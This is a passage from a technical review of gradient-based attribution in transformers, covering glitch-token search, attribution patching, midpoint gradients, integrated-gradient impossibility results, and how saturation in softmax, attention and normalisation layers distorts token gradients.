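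Wu and colleagues argue that programs such as AutoPrompt have to test many candidates at each step because they rely on first-order estimates for distant tokens, where such estimates are poor. Their results fit this explanation. Their search generally found fewer glitch tokens as the neighbourhood it could choose from grew, and it also found fewer when it could choose from the entire vocabulary. Testing one candidate at each step instead of eight made little difference.

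On average over ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that the program checked were glitch tokens, a precision of 61 per cent. Of the first 2,000, 980 were glitch tokens, or 49 per cent. Magikarp, an older method that looks for unusual embeddings such as very short ones, found 554 in its first 1,000 and 886 in its first 2,000. Results varied widely between models. All of the first 1,000 tokens the program checked were glitch tokens in two Qwen models, but only 219 were in Mistral-7B. Precision can be higher in models that have more glitch tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, Magikarp found more glitch tokens than the program in the first 1,000 (664 against 568) but fewer in the first 2,000 (935 against 1,164).

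These figures are consistent with an estimation error that grows with distance, but they measure the success of the search, not the error itself. Glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space, so a program that moved to random neighbours of a known glitch token might also do well. The researchers varied the neighbourhood, the number of candidates and the starting token, but never removed the gradient. The clustering could also explain part of the decline in larger neighbourhoods, which extend beyond the cluster.

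### The same formula inside the network

In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal vector with its value from another text and observes how the output changes. Attribution patching, the older method that Hanna and colleagues tried to improve, approximates this effect with the swap estimate. Fewer layers follow an internal vector than an embedding, so the accuracy of attribution patching does not directly show how accurate the estimate is for token swaps.

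Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and measured effects on a difference between logits for the connections between components of a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the researchers took as a sign that the estimates are about twice as large as the true effects.

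The slope of 0.531 does not by itself show that the estimates are off by a consistent factor of two, because random errors in the estimates could flatten the line as much. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and the slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. That ratio is therefore 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02, so the estimated and measured effects varied by about the same amount.

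There is better evidence of overestimation for the few connections with unusually large estimates. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the most extreme of these from its first value to its second, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the total change. They found the same pattern for the other outliers. But selecting the largest estimates tends to select cases where the error added to the effect.

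Even so, the ranking was useful. Earlier studies had identified, largely by hand, which connections matter for three tasks. On two of these tasks, ranking connections by their estimated effects recovered those connections better than an established method that measures the effects directly. On the Python task, measuring the effects of the shortlisted connections afterwards improved the result further.

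Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, report much closer agreement. Their aim is to shorten the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. One of their scores estimates how far the log-probability of the correct answer would fall if a token's internal state h at one layer became zero. The estimate is h·g, where g is the gradient at that state, so it is gradient times input for an internal vector. To test it, they multiplied the state by 1 − ε for increasing values of ε and measured the fall D(ε). If the output were linear, then

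D(ε) / (h·g) = ε

for every ε. On eight solutions to school mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median of this ratio stayed within about 10 per cent of ε.

The median covers only the quarter of token and layer combinations for which complete removal had the largest effect. This leaves out most states where the estimate is large but the true effect is small, and such states would mislead someone who has only the estimates. A median can also be right even when many individual ratios are far too high or too low.

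In a separate test of the ranking, Zhao and colleagues combined the estimates from all layers into one score per token and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the exact intervention. Of the tokens in the top 30 per cent by the estimate, 72 per cent were also in the top 30 per cent by the exact effect. For the top half, the agreement was 81 per cent. Random rankings would agree on 30 and 50 per cent. For a second score, which estimates what happens when a token's state replaces the final state in a run without reasoning, the figures were 68 and 76 per cent.

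The largest of these tests, in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In one task, "sweet" and "cherished" in a film review become "vile" and "hated", and the output is the log odds of "terrible" against "great" as the next word. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole state at one position and layer with its value from the other text. At the output of the last layer, the estimate of the average effect was off by a median of 0.05 to 3.8 per cent, depending on the model. At positions inside six smaller models, it was typically 1 to 3 per cent too high. However, these estimates use the gradient halfway between the two states, not the gradient at the original text.

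### Taking the gradient at the midpoint

As before, φ(t) is the output at a fraction t of the way along the straight line from the old vector to the new one. The true effect of the replacement is the average of φ′(t) over that line. The ordinary estimate, φ′(0), has a leading error of −½φ″. The midpoint estimate, φ′(½), has no error of this order because the slope is above its midpoint value on one half of the line by about as much as it is below it on the other. The midpoint estimate's leading error is −φ‴/24.

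Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the two estimates on test sets that contain every pair of texts in both directions. For the reverse replacement, the ordinary estimate uses the gradient at the other end of the line. At the last layer's output, averaging over the two directions therefore gives the mean of φ′(0) and φ′(1), and the second-order errors cancel. The remaining errors are

½[φ′(0) + φ′(1)] − true effect ≈ φ‴/12

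φ′(½) − true effect ≈ −φ‴/24

so the midpoint should halve the error and reverse its sign. The measurements match this closely. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases in which neither was zero, and the median ratio between them was −0.52. Adding one third of the first estimate to two thirds of the second cancels both errors, a method of numerical integration called Simpson's rule.

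The two-word model shows how the rule depends on distance. The table lists how much the probability of a positive review falls when another word replaces "great" in the text "great good".

| Fall in probability | "great" to "good" | "great" to "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.0155 | 0.498 |
| Estimate from the gradient at "great" | 0.0049 | 0.015 |
| Estimate from the gradient at the new word | 0.0353 | 1.500 |
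| Average of these two estimates | 0.0201 | 0.757 |
| Estimate from the gradient at the midpoint | 0.0133 | 0.271 |
| One third average, two thirds midpoint | 0.0156 | 0.433 |

For the shorter swap, the average of the two ends is 0.0046 too high and the midpoint estimate is 0.0022 too low, so the ratio of the second error to the first is −0.48. For the longer swap, the errors are 0.260 and −0.226, and the ratio is −0.87 because higher-order terms are no longer small. Simpson's rule is almost exact for "good" but 13 per cent too low for "dull".

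A search program has to estimate the effect of a swap in one direction, where the halving rule does not apply and using the midpoint can reduce the error by more than half. For "great" to "good", it reduces the error from 0.0106 to 0.0022, or to about a fifth of its size. Inside the network, where the two directions no longer cancel exactly, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the midpoint gave the better estimate at 79 to 86 per cent of the places they tested.

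Each replacement has its own midpoint, so the midpoint gradient, like a full path, doesn't help scan a vocabulary. It can still serve as a check. If its estimate is very different from the ordinary gradient's, the output must curve strongly between the two texts.

### Why the measurements disagree

| Study | What changes | Output | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardoso and colleagues | One token, at any distance | Activation of an internal feature | Individual swaps that raised the activation | Nearly even spread over the top 1,024 ranks, with larger gains near the top |
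| Wu and colleagues' *GlitchMiner* | One token, to one of its 32 nearest neighbours | Entropy of the next-token prediction | Tokens the search chose to check | 61% glitch tokens among the first 1,000 |
| Syed and colleagues | One internal connection, to its value on another text | Difference between logits | All connections, each averaged over texts | R² = 0.27 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One token's state at one layer, shrunk gradually | Log-probability of the answer | The quarter with the largest true effects | Median within about 10% |
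| Tanyel and Ayvaz | The whole state at one position and layer | Log odds of two answers | Averages over pairs of texts | Median error of 0.05 to 3.8% at the last layer, with midpoint gradients |

Step size explains some of the difference. The leading error grows with the square of the distance, so the relative error is only about a tenth as large at a tenth of the distance. The gradual shrinking in Zhao and colleagues' test therefore includes many steps that are easier to predict than complete removal, whereas a token swap always covers the full distance.

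The accuracy of the linear estimate also depends on which output it predicts and how much computation remains before that output. After the last layer, a model only normalises the state and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, so an almost linear response is to be expected. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's data, the estimate was less accurate for Gemma-2-9B, the main exception, which limits its logits with a function that flattens out at high and low values. Removing the limit eliminated most of the difference from other models. A sparse-autoencoder feature is harder to predict because it is inactive on most texts and may respond sharply to a particular word.

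Averaging can make estimates seem more accurate than they are for individual cases. Suppose two swaps each change the output by 1, but the estimates are 0 and 2. The average estimate is right, although both predictions are wrong. Tanyel and Ayvaz report errors in averages over many pairs, and at the last layer their two-way test sets also cancel the leading error of the ordinary gradient. Errors on different connections don't cancel this way in correlations across individual connections, like the one Syed and colleagues report.

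The way replacements are selected for testing can make the linear estimate look more or less accurate. Selecting those with large true effects leaves out false alarms, where the estimate is large but the true effect is small, and selecting extreme estimates picks up more of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a related pattern when they replaced only the part of a state that lies along one direction. For directions they had not trained to change the output, the median effect in each model was between 0.96 and 1.03 times the first-order estimate. For directions trained to make a particular answer more likely, it was between 1.05 and 1.19 times the estimate. Training had found effects that the linear approximation missed, mostly from changes in attention. Search programs select tokens in a similar way, so the estimate may be less accurate for the replacements they choose than for typical ones.

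A search over the vocabulary combines the harder conditions for the linear estimate. It takes a full-length step, passes the change through every layer, evaluates individual swaps, and chooses among them by their extreme estimates. Only the study by Cardoso and colleagues tests all these conditions together, and it found a noisy ranking. The small errors at internal states show that a transformer can be close to linear over real distances, but they don't justify trusting the estimate for a particular token swap.

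### Gradient scores and the effects of removing tokens

An older line of research compares gradients with the effects of removing tokens. It began partly as a dispute over whether attention weights can explain a transformer's output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) recounts that Jain and Wallace reported in 2019 that attention weights do not correlate well with gradients and other measures of importance. In the same year, Serrano and Smith set individual attention weights to zero and found that gradients predicted the effects better than the weights did. However, setting an attention weight to zero is a different change from removing a token.

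Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested gradients on whole tokens. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini to answer questions about a text or summarise it, and a version of Qwen to reason before answering. For each sentence a model wrote, they took the gradient of the sentence's log-probability at the embedding of each token the model had read, and scored the token by summing the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates.

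They tested the scores in two ways. First, they removed the five highest-scoring tokens and measured how much the log-probability fell. Second, they made random removals, dropping each token with a probability of one half. For each random removal, they added up the scores of the remaining tokens and checked whether higher sums went with higher probabilities of the original sentence. They measured this agreement with a rank correlation, so only the order of the predictions counted.

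The gradient scores did consistently worse than the researchers' own method, which combines the attention weights that each of the model's heads computes separately. The method learns how much each head should count from 64,000 trial removals. Once trained, it scores a new text more than eight times as fast as a single backward pass. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many removals for each text, even where a simple average of the attention weights did poorly.

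The fitted linear models assign one number to each token and predict the effect of a removal by adding up these numbers, so they cannot represent interactions between tokens. If they still rank large removals well, interactions cannot be the main reason the gradient fails. The fitted numbers come from large changes, whereas the gradient comes from an infinitesimal one, and Han and colleagues argue that a linear function can fit one range of changes but not the other.

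However, the comparison does not test the swap estimate. The sum of absolute values has no sign and includes no displacement, and removing a token does not involve a displacement anyway. A fairer test of linearity would replace each token with a fixed alternative and multiply the gradient by the difference between the embeddings.

Results from Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the size of the gradient alone is a poor guide. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on shortened reasoning and tested it on school mathematics. When they chose which tokens to keep by summing the gradient's absolute values at one layer, accuracy was 11.9 per cent lower than after training on full reasoning. With their own score, which multiplies gradients by internal states, it was 2.4 per cent lower. Their score also differs in covering all layers and including the second kind of estimate.

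Some definitions of a leave-one-out effect keep the text at its original length, which makes them more suitable for comparison with a gradient. In Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, the score of the prompt token at position i is

Aᵢ = log p(response | prompt) − log Σᵥ p(v | rest of prompt) · p(response | prompt with v at position i)

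The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and weights each possible token v by its probability under the language model, given the words on both sides. This resembles Harbecke and Alt's method, but it uses the model's own probabilities instead of BERT's. Computing the sum exactly requires a separate run for every possible token at every position.

The swap estimate could approximate all these terms from one gradient of the response's log-probability, but small errors would matter. Each term contains a probability, so the estimated change in log-probability must be exponentiated. An estimate that is too high by 3 makes its term about 20 times too large, and a few such terms could dominate the sum even if most of the estimates were good.

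### What integrated gradients cannot reveal

Integrated gradients avoid the error of a single gradient by using the whole path from a baseline. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this does not make them a reliable guide to how a model responds to other changes. The theorems cover all scores that satisfy completeness and linearity (the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores), including integrated gradients and SHAP. For classes of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near the input.

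A variant of the two-word model makes the reason clear. Let the logit be h(x) + h(y), where x and y are the embeddings of the two words and h is some smooth function. Take "great great" as the text and "dull dull" as the baseline. Because the two positions do not interact, the integrated gradients score of each "great" is

h(4) − h(−2)

which is 6 if h(4) = 4 and h(−2) = −2. The score is the same whatever h does between these two embeddings. In the original model, h(2) = 2, so replacing one "great" with "good" lowers the logit by 2. In another model, h(2) could be 9, and the same replacement would raise the logit by 5. The slope of h at "great" could also be positive or negative. A researcher who knows only the score of 6 cannot tell which model produced it.

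These two models give different outputs for "good great", so a single run on that text is enough to distinguish them, unlike the altered models, which agree on every text. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers define exactly what they want to know about the model and then run it on the relevant inputs, which can work better than more complex attribution methods.

Integrated gradients still have some uses despite the theorems. In this example, the score gives the exact effect of replacing one "great" with "dull", because that is the change from the baseline. When positions interact, the scores still add up to the effect of changing all the words together. The theorems also describe what is possible across a whole class of models, so they do not show that integrated gradients are uninformative about a particular trained transformer, which may belong to a much more regular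 group.

A limit on the curvature of h would rule out the contradictory models in the example. If the curvature never exceeds M, replacing one "great" with "good" must change the logit by an amount within 4M of −2, the value on a straight line between the two known points. With M below 0.5, the score of 6 guarantees that this replacement lowers the logit. The theorems do not apply to the plain gradient, which lacks completeness, but the swap estimate needs a similar limit on curvature before it can guarantee whether a real replacement raises or lowers the logit.

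## Where transformers saturate and what that does to token gradients

A saturated output is flat at the text and steep further away, so it curves strongly in between and no tight limit on its curvature holds. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated saturation in 2016 in an image network and a recurrent language model. Transformers have different components, and each kind can flatten the output in its own way.

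There is little direct evidence of long plateaus in transformers. Zhang and colleagues found near-zero gradients at both ends of a path in GPT-2, but they examined only one connection and sampled the path at five points. In SwinT, a transformer that classifies images, integrated gradients performed about as well as gradient times input. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) attributes this to a long plateau, where evenly spaced samples mostly repeat the gradient at the input. The paper infers the plateau from the similar test results, which could have other causes. There is better evidence about individual components.

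### The output probability

Let p be the probability of the target token and ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. With two labels, ℓ is the single logit. With a larger vocabulary, it is the target's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. The derivative of ℓ with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so by the chain rule

∇p = p(1 − p)∇ℓ

∇log p = (1/p)∇p = (1 − p)∇ℓ

| Probability p | Factor for the probability, p(1 − p) | Factor for the log-probability, 1 − p |
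|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When the model is almost certain, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability are both about a thousandth of the gradient of the log-odds. When the probability is near zero, its gradient is also small, but the gradient of the log-probability is not. For the recurrent network that gave the second "ual" a probability of 0.0062, every gradient of the probability was about 160 times smaller than the gradient of the log-odds.

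For a single prediction, the factor is the same at every position and for every possible replacement, so it cannot change a ranking. It matters when someone reads the size of a score as the size of an effect, or when a score combines several predictions. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.999. The gradient of the summed log-probability weights the first token's log-odds gradient by 0.5 and the second's by 0.001, so a prompt word that matters only for the second token will seem unimportant.

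Saturation also affects methods that trace a model's answers to its training documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that it was known which documents had taught each fact. Most of the methods it tested compare the gradient of the loss on a question with the gradient of the loss on each document. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, so its gradient nearly vanishes for tokens that the model predicts with confidence. After training, these include the tokens that state the fact. In one example, a relevant document ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with cross-entropy and first with the log-odds.

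Yu and colleagues also tried scoring each document by only its highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the simplest method found 1 per cent of the relevant documents with cross-entropy and all tokens. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised this to 30 per cent, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35 per cent, and doing both raised it to 100 per cent. Across several methods and data sets, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points. These gradients are with respect to the model's weights, but the factor 1 − p enters at the output, before backpropagation reaches the weights or the token embeddings, so it shrinks both gradients by the same proportion.

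Differentiating the logit or the log-odds removes this factor, but the factor comes from only the last of many nonlinear steps in a transformer. The layers below can still make the logit flat, as they did in Inception.

### Saturated attention

An attention head at one position computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it can read. Each comparison gives an attention score aⱼ. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights sⱼ, which add up to 1, and the head's output is the average of the positions' value vectors under these weights. The derivatives of the softmax are

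∂sⱼ/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and ∂sₖ/∂aⱼ = −sₖsⱼ for k ≠ j

The factor p(1 − p) therefore appears again inside every attention head, so when an attention weight p is close to 0 or 1, small changes to queries and keys hardly affect it.

Suppose an attention head reads two positions with scores of 8 and 0. The attention weight on the first position is 0.9997, and its slope with respect to that position's score is 0.000335. If a new key lowers that score by 10, the linear estimate of the change in the weight is −0.0034. The weight actually falls to 0.119, a change of −0.880, about 260 times the estimate.

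When a head's attention saturates, the token it attends to still gets a gradient through its value vector. The derivative of the head's output with respect to that vector is the attention weight, which is almost 1. The gradient therefore reflects what the head copies from the token, but not that another token might make the head attend elsewhere.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for this error in Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used attribution patching, which applies the swap estimate to internal vectors, and compared its ranking of components with the measured effects. In one test, the model completed "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", and the replacement vectors came from a run on "City: Beijing, Country: China". Many components, especially queries and keys, had large effects but low estimates. For many of these, the replacement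 changed the attention weights substantially, as expected if saturation caused the error.

Their remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and use the linear approximation only for what comes after it. For a new query, the estimated effect on the output f is

Σₖ (new sₖ − old sₖ) · ∂f/∂sₖ

Replacing a key requires the same calculation for every query that attends to it. The replacement changes only one score per query, and the other weights stay in the same proportion to one another, so a short formula gives the new weights. Making the correction for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

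In the Barcelona test on the largest model, the correction accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components. Kramár and colleagues graph how many forward passes it takes to find and confirm the most important components, but give no overall figure for the gain. They evaluated the rankings rather than the accuracy of the estimated effects. They found that a small minority of components caused most of the remaining difficulty.

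Feed-forward layers can saturate too, because their activation functions are flat or nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. Kramár and colleagues propose a similar remedy for these layers: estimate the change in the activation function's input, then apply the function exactly. Neither remedy extends easily to token swaps, because a new token can change the queries, keys and activations in every layer, and computing them all exactly would mean running the model again.

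Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid flat regions by replacing the straight path between two sets of activations with one that follows the direction in which the model's output approaches its target fastest. This improved the selection of important connections by up to 17.7 per cent over earlier gradient methods. But their score multiplies the average gradient along this curved path by the difference between its endpoints. This product is not the path integral, so the scores are not guaranteed to add up to the change in output.

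### Attention that compensates for lost scores

The gradient at an attention score can also vanish when the softmax is at its steepest. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head assigns weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If the first score drops out, softmax moves its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output stays 1. The same happens if only the second score drops out. If both drop out, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call this compensation between positions attention self-repair.

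To see what happens to the gradient, let z be the model's output and gₖ = ∂z/∂sₖ the gradient at an attention weight. Combining this with the softmax derivatives gives

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The sum equals gⱼ minus the weighted average of all the gₖ. A score therefore has a large gradient only if its position contributes something different from the head's current output. In the example, the gradient at the first weight is 1, but the gradient at the first score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0.

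Edin and colleagues prove a general version. If all positions with weights above a small threshold ε have the same gₖ, then the gradient at any of their scores is at most

ε sⱼ Σₖ |gⱼ − gₖ|

where the sum runs over the positions at or below the threshold. This can be tiny even when every gradient at a heavily weighted position is large.

They looked for cases in real models by taking the most influential 1 per cent of attention weights and searching for heads in which the gradients gₖ were nearly equal at all positions with weights above 0.01. Every input had such cases, between 65 and 1,200 on average depending on the model and the data. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

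The paper's method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways and leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The first change recomputes the softmax with all scores divided by 2, which makes the weights more even. Suppose the three weights in the example are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The gradient at the first score depends on the product of the first and third weights, which this change raises from 0.005 to 0.031. The third position, the head's alternative to the two equal ones, now has more weight, so less of the gradient cancels.

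The second change treats the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant. The third halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. The product is quadratic in the input, so gradient times input gives 360, twice the effect of setting the input to zero.

One benchmark tests how well methods find the connections that produce a model's behaviour. GIM averaged 2.13 on its measure of how well the model's performance is preserved, compared with 1.56 for averaging gradients along a path between two inputs, 0.93 for a single gradient and 0.27 for a random selection. GIM and the path method did about equally well on the benchmark's other measure.

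Edin and colleagues also scored tokens in six data sets, including film reviews and questions about a text. They measured how much the prediction worsened when they removed the highest-scoring tokens and when they kept only those tokens. The table gives averages over the data sets for the five models on which they also tried leaving out each change.

| Method | Loss when top tokens are removed (higher is better) | Loss when only top tokens are kept (lower is better) |
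|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| GIM without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GIM without the constant divisor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GIM without the halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Although self-repair is the paper's main finding, the softmax change contributes least to the improvement in token scores, and the other two changes account for almost all of it. Self-repair is evidently common, but these tests give little reason to think it is the main source of error in token gradients.

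The small gradient is also correct for an edit that changes only one of the two scores, because the output does stay the same. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the joint effect is appropriate only when a change affects several interacting scores at once, and that with GIM they assume every change does.

### Normalisation layers

Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard size. The common method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by √(ε + Var), where Var is their variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradient times input, summed over the coordinates entering this step, is almost zero.

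The reason is that normalisation removes scale. Ignore ε and multiply the input vector x by a positive number c. The mean and the standard deviation are also multiplied by c, so the normalised vector does not change, and neither does any output f that depends on x only through it. The derivative of f with respect to c is therefore zero. At c = 1, the chain rule gives this derivative as

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0

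which is gradient times input. With ε included, Ali and colleagues show that the sum before normalisation equals the sum after it multiplied by

ε/(ε + Var)

For ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains.

How saturation affects token scores depends on where the model normalises. BERT adds a token's embedding to vectors for its position and text segment, then immediately normalises the sum. The gradient times this sum is almost zero at every position. The gradient times the token embedding alone can be nonzero, but it is almost exactly the negative of the same product for the other two vectors combined. Ranking words by this score is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by the score for their position and segment vectors with the sign reversed.

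Llama and similar models give each layer a normalised copy of the vector and carry the original past the layer. In these models, only the part of the gradient that passes through the copy cancels in gradient times input. If ε is negligible, gradient times input therefore leaves out everything that the first attention layer takes from the token.

The gradient is correct in these cases, because making an embedding 1 per cent longer does not change its normalised version. Scale invariance removes only the gradient's component along the line through zero and the embedding. The direction to another token is usually different, so scale invariance does not make the swap estimate zero.

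Attention can also make the total of gradient times input across a head too large or too small, because the attention weights depend on the same vectors they average. Ali and colleagues remove both problems by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisors as constants during the backward pass, then computing gradient times input as usual. Golden later held the same quantities constant to build the detached Jacobian.

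To test the scores, they replaced every token of a text with the unknown token, restored the originals from highest score to lowest, and averaged the probability of the correct class as the tokens were restored. Across seven text data sets, the average was 0.55 for a random order and 0.71 for ordinary gradient times input. The latter rose to 0.72 with only the attention weights fixed, 0.76 with only the divisors fixed, and 0.77 with both fixed. As in the tests of GIM, the change to normalisation made more difference than the change to attention.

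In a model that only divides a vector by its length, Kramár and colleagues found that treating the divisor as constant almost always improves a swap estimate when the angle between the old and new vectors is more than 60 degrees, and often worsens it when the angle is smaller. For example, if (1, 0) is replaced by (0, 1), the true output becomes (0, 1). The constant divisor gives exactly that, while the ordinary gradient gives (1, 1). If (1, 0) is instead replaced by (1.1, 0), the true output stays at (1, 0). The ordinary gradient is then exact, while the constant divisor gives (1.1, 0). Many token swaps may well exceed 60 degrees, but this analysis did not involve a trained model.

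### Networks with known answers

Nobody knows the correct token scores for a trained transformer, so it is hard to say how much saturation distorts them. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of small recurrent networks (LSTMs) by hand. These networks use the same kinds of saturating functions as transformers, and Hao could choose how saturated the functions were.

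One network reads strings of the letters a, b, c and d. It has to detect whether the string contains a followed by b, b by c, c by d or d by c, with any number of letters in between. In "accb", the a and the b make the answer yes, and both c's are irrelevant. The network counts letters and pairs in steps of tanh(u), where Hao chose the number u. The slope of tanh is 0.63 at u = 0.7 but less than a millionth at u = 8.

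At u = 8, gradient times input was zero for all four letters. Integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at u = 64, so saturation affected them much less. But their scores differed visibly between u = 8, 16 and 64, even though the step size changed by less than 0.001 and the three networks classified every string the same way. This is probably because the steep part of the path moves closer to the baseline as u grows. The function tanh(uα) completes 96 per cent of its rise by α = 0.25 when u = 8, but by α = 0.03 when u = 64. Near the baseline, the rest of the network is in a different state, and evenly spaced samples can miss much of the rise.

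Hao built a second network for the same task, which tracks its current state instead of counting. In another test, Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no valid pair remained, and recorded how much of the string this removed.

| Scores used | Share deleted, counting network | Share deleted, state-tracking network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
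| Setting each letter to zero and rerunning | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients were nearly perfect on one network and almost useless on the other, even though both solve the task without error. On the second network, gradient times input gave only the last letter a non-zero score. Rerunning that network worked better, but the inputs for the reruns included zero vectors, which make it start again.

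A third network predicts the next closing bracket in strings such as "[([]". Its internal values are so saturated that the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients were all zero to within 0.00001. By completeness, exact integrated gradients cannot all be zero if the output differs between the string and the baseline. The whole change probably occurred between the baseline and the first sample point. Checking that the scores add up to the difference in output would reveal this failure, but not the one in the state-tracking network, where the scores can have the correct sum and still be poorly divided among the tokens.

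### Three causes of a small gradient

A token gradient can be small because the output is flat near the token's current embedding but changes further away, because the token affects the output through several paths whose contributions cancel, or because the output doesn't depend on the token.

Two paths whose slopes cancel at one text may not cancel at another, so a zero gradient can be misleading. If one path adds x to the output and another subtracts x, the gradient correctly gives zero effect for any replacement. If the second path subtracts tanh(x) instead, the slopes still cancel at x = 0, but moving x to 3 raises the output by 2.0.

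Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation was a second source of missed components. An internal vector can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can partly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the effect through later layers is −9, for a total of 1. If the linear estimate of the later-layer effect is 10 per cent too large, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

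To detect such cases, the researchers repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A component whose paths cancel then gets a larger score, because blocking a layer removes some of the paths that were cancelling the others. For three neurons that this method recovered, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two fit the explanation. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between paths through later layers. The method takes one backward pass per layer, and it helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, since paths that cancel on one prompt often do not on another.

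No single test separates the three causes, but a combination can.

| Test | Flatness | Cancellation | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the token and run the model | Output changes if the new token lies beyond the flat region | Output changes if the paths no longer cancel | No change |
| Take gradients along the line to the new token | They grow | They may grow | They stay near zero |
| Block one path in the backward pass | Usually still small | Becomes large | Still small |
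| Replace several tokens together | Can reveal tokens that substitute for each other | Can reveal attention self-repair | Adding this token to the group makes no difference |

Running the model on a real replacement is the most important of these tests, because it measures how replacing the token affects the output. If the output changes, the token is relevant, whatever its gradient. If the output stays the same, the token may be irrelevant, or it may be redundant, like "superb" in a review that also contains "magnificent".

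A simpler check, which needs no extra runs, is to compare gradient times input with the gradient's norm. If the first is small but the second is large, the output still changes in some directions. Either the products for individual coordinates have cancelled, or the gradient lies mostly at right angles to the embedding, as it does before a normalisation layer. Integrated gradients can also be zero for variables that affect the output. For example, the function x + y − 2xy is 0 when x and y are both 0 and when both are 1, and integrated gradients from the first point to the second are zero for both variables. But at the second point, setting either variable to zero raises the output to 1. The *Retraining Scheme* paper describes the same kind of failure, in which opposing contributions cancel along the path.

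Irrelevance is the hardest of the three to establish, because an untested replacement or combination might always have an effect. Kramár and colleagues address this statistically for internal components. They replace random subsets of the components not on the shortlist, compare the effects of subsets with and without each component, and calculate an upper limit on the largest effect the shortlist could have missed. A researcher could do the same with tokens, but the calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is least reliable for tokens that can substitute for each other.
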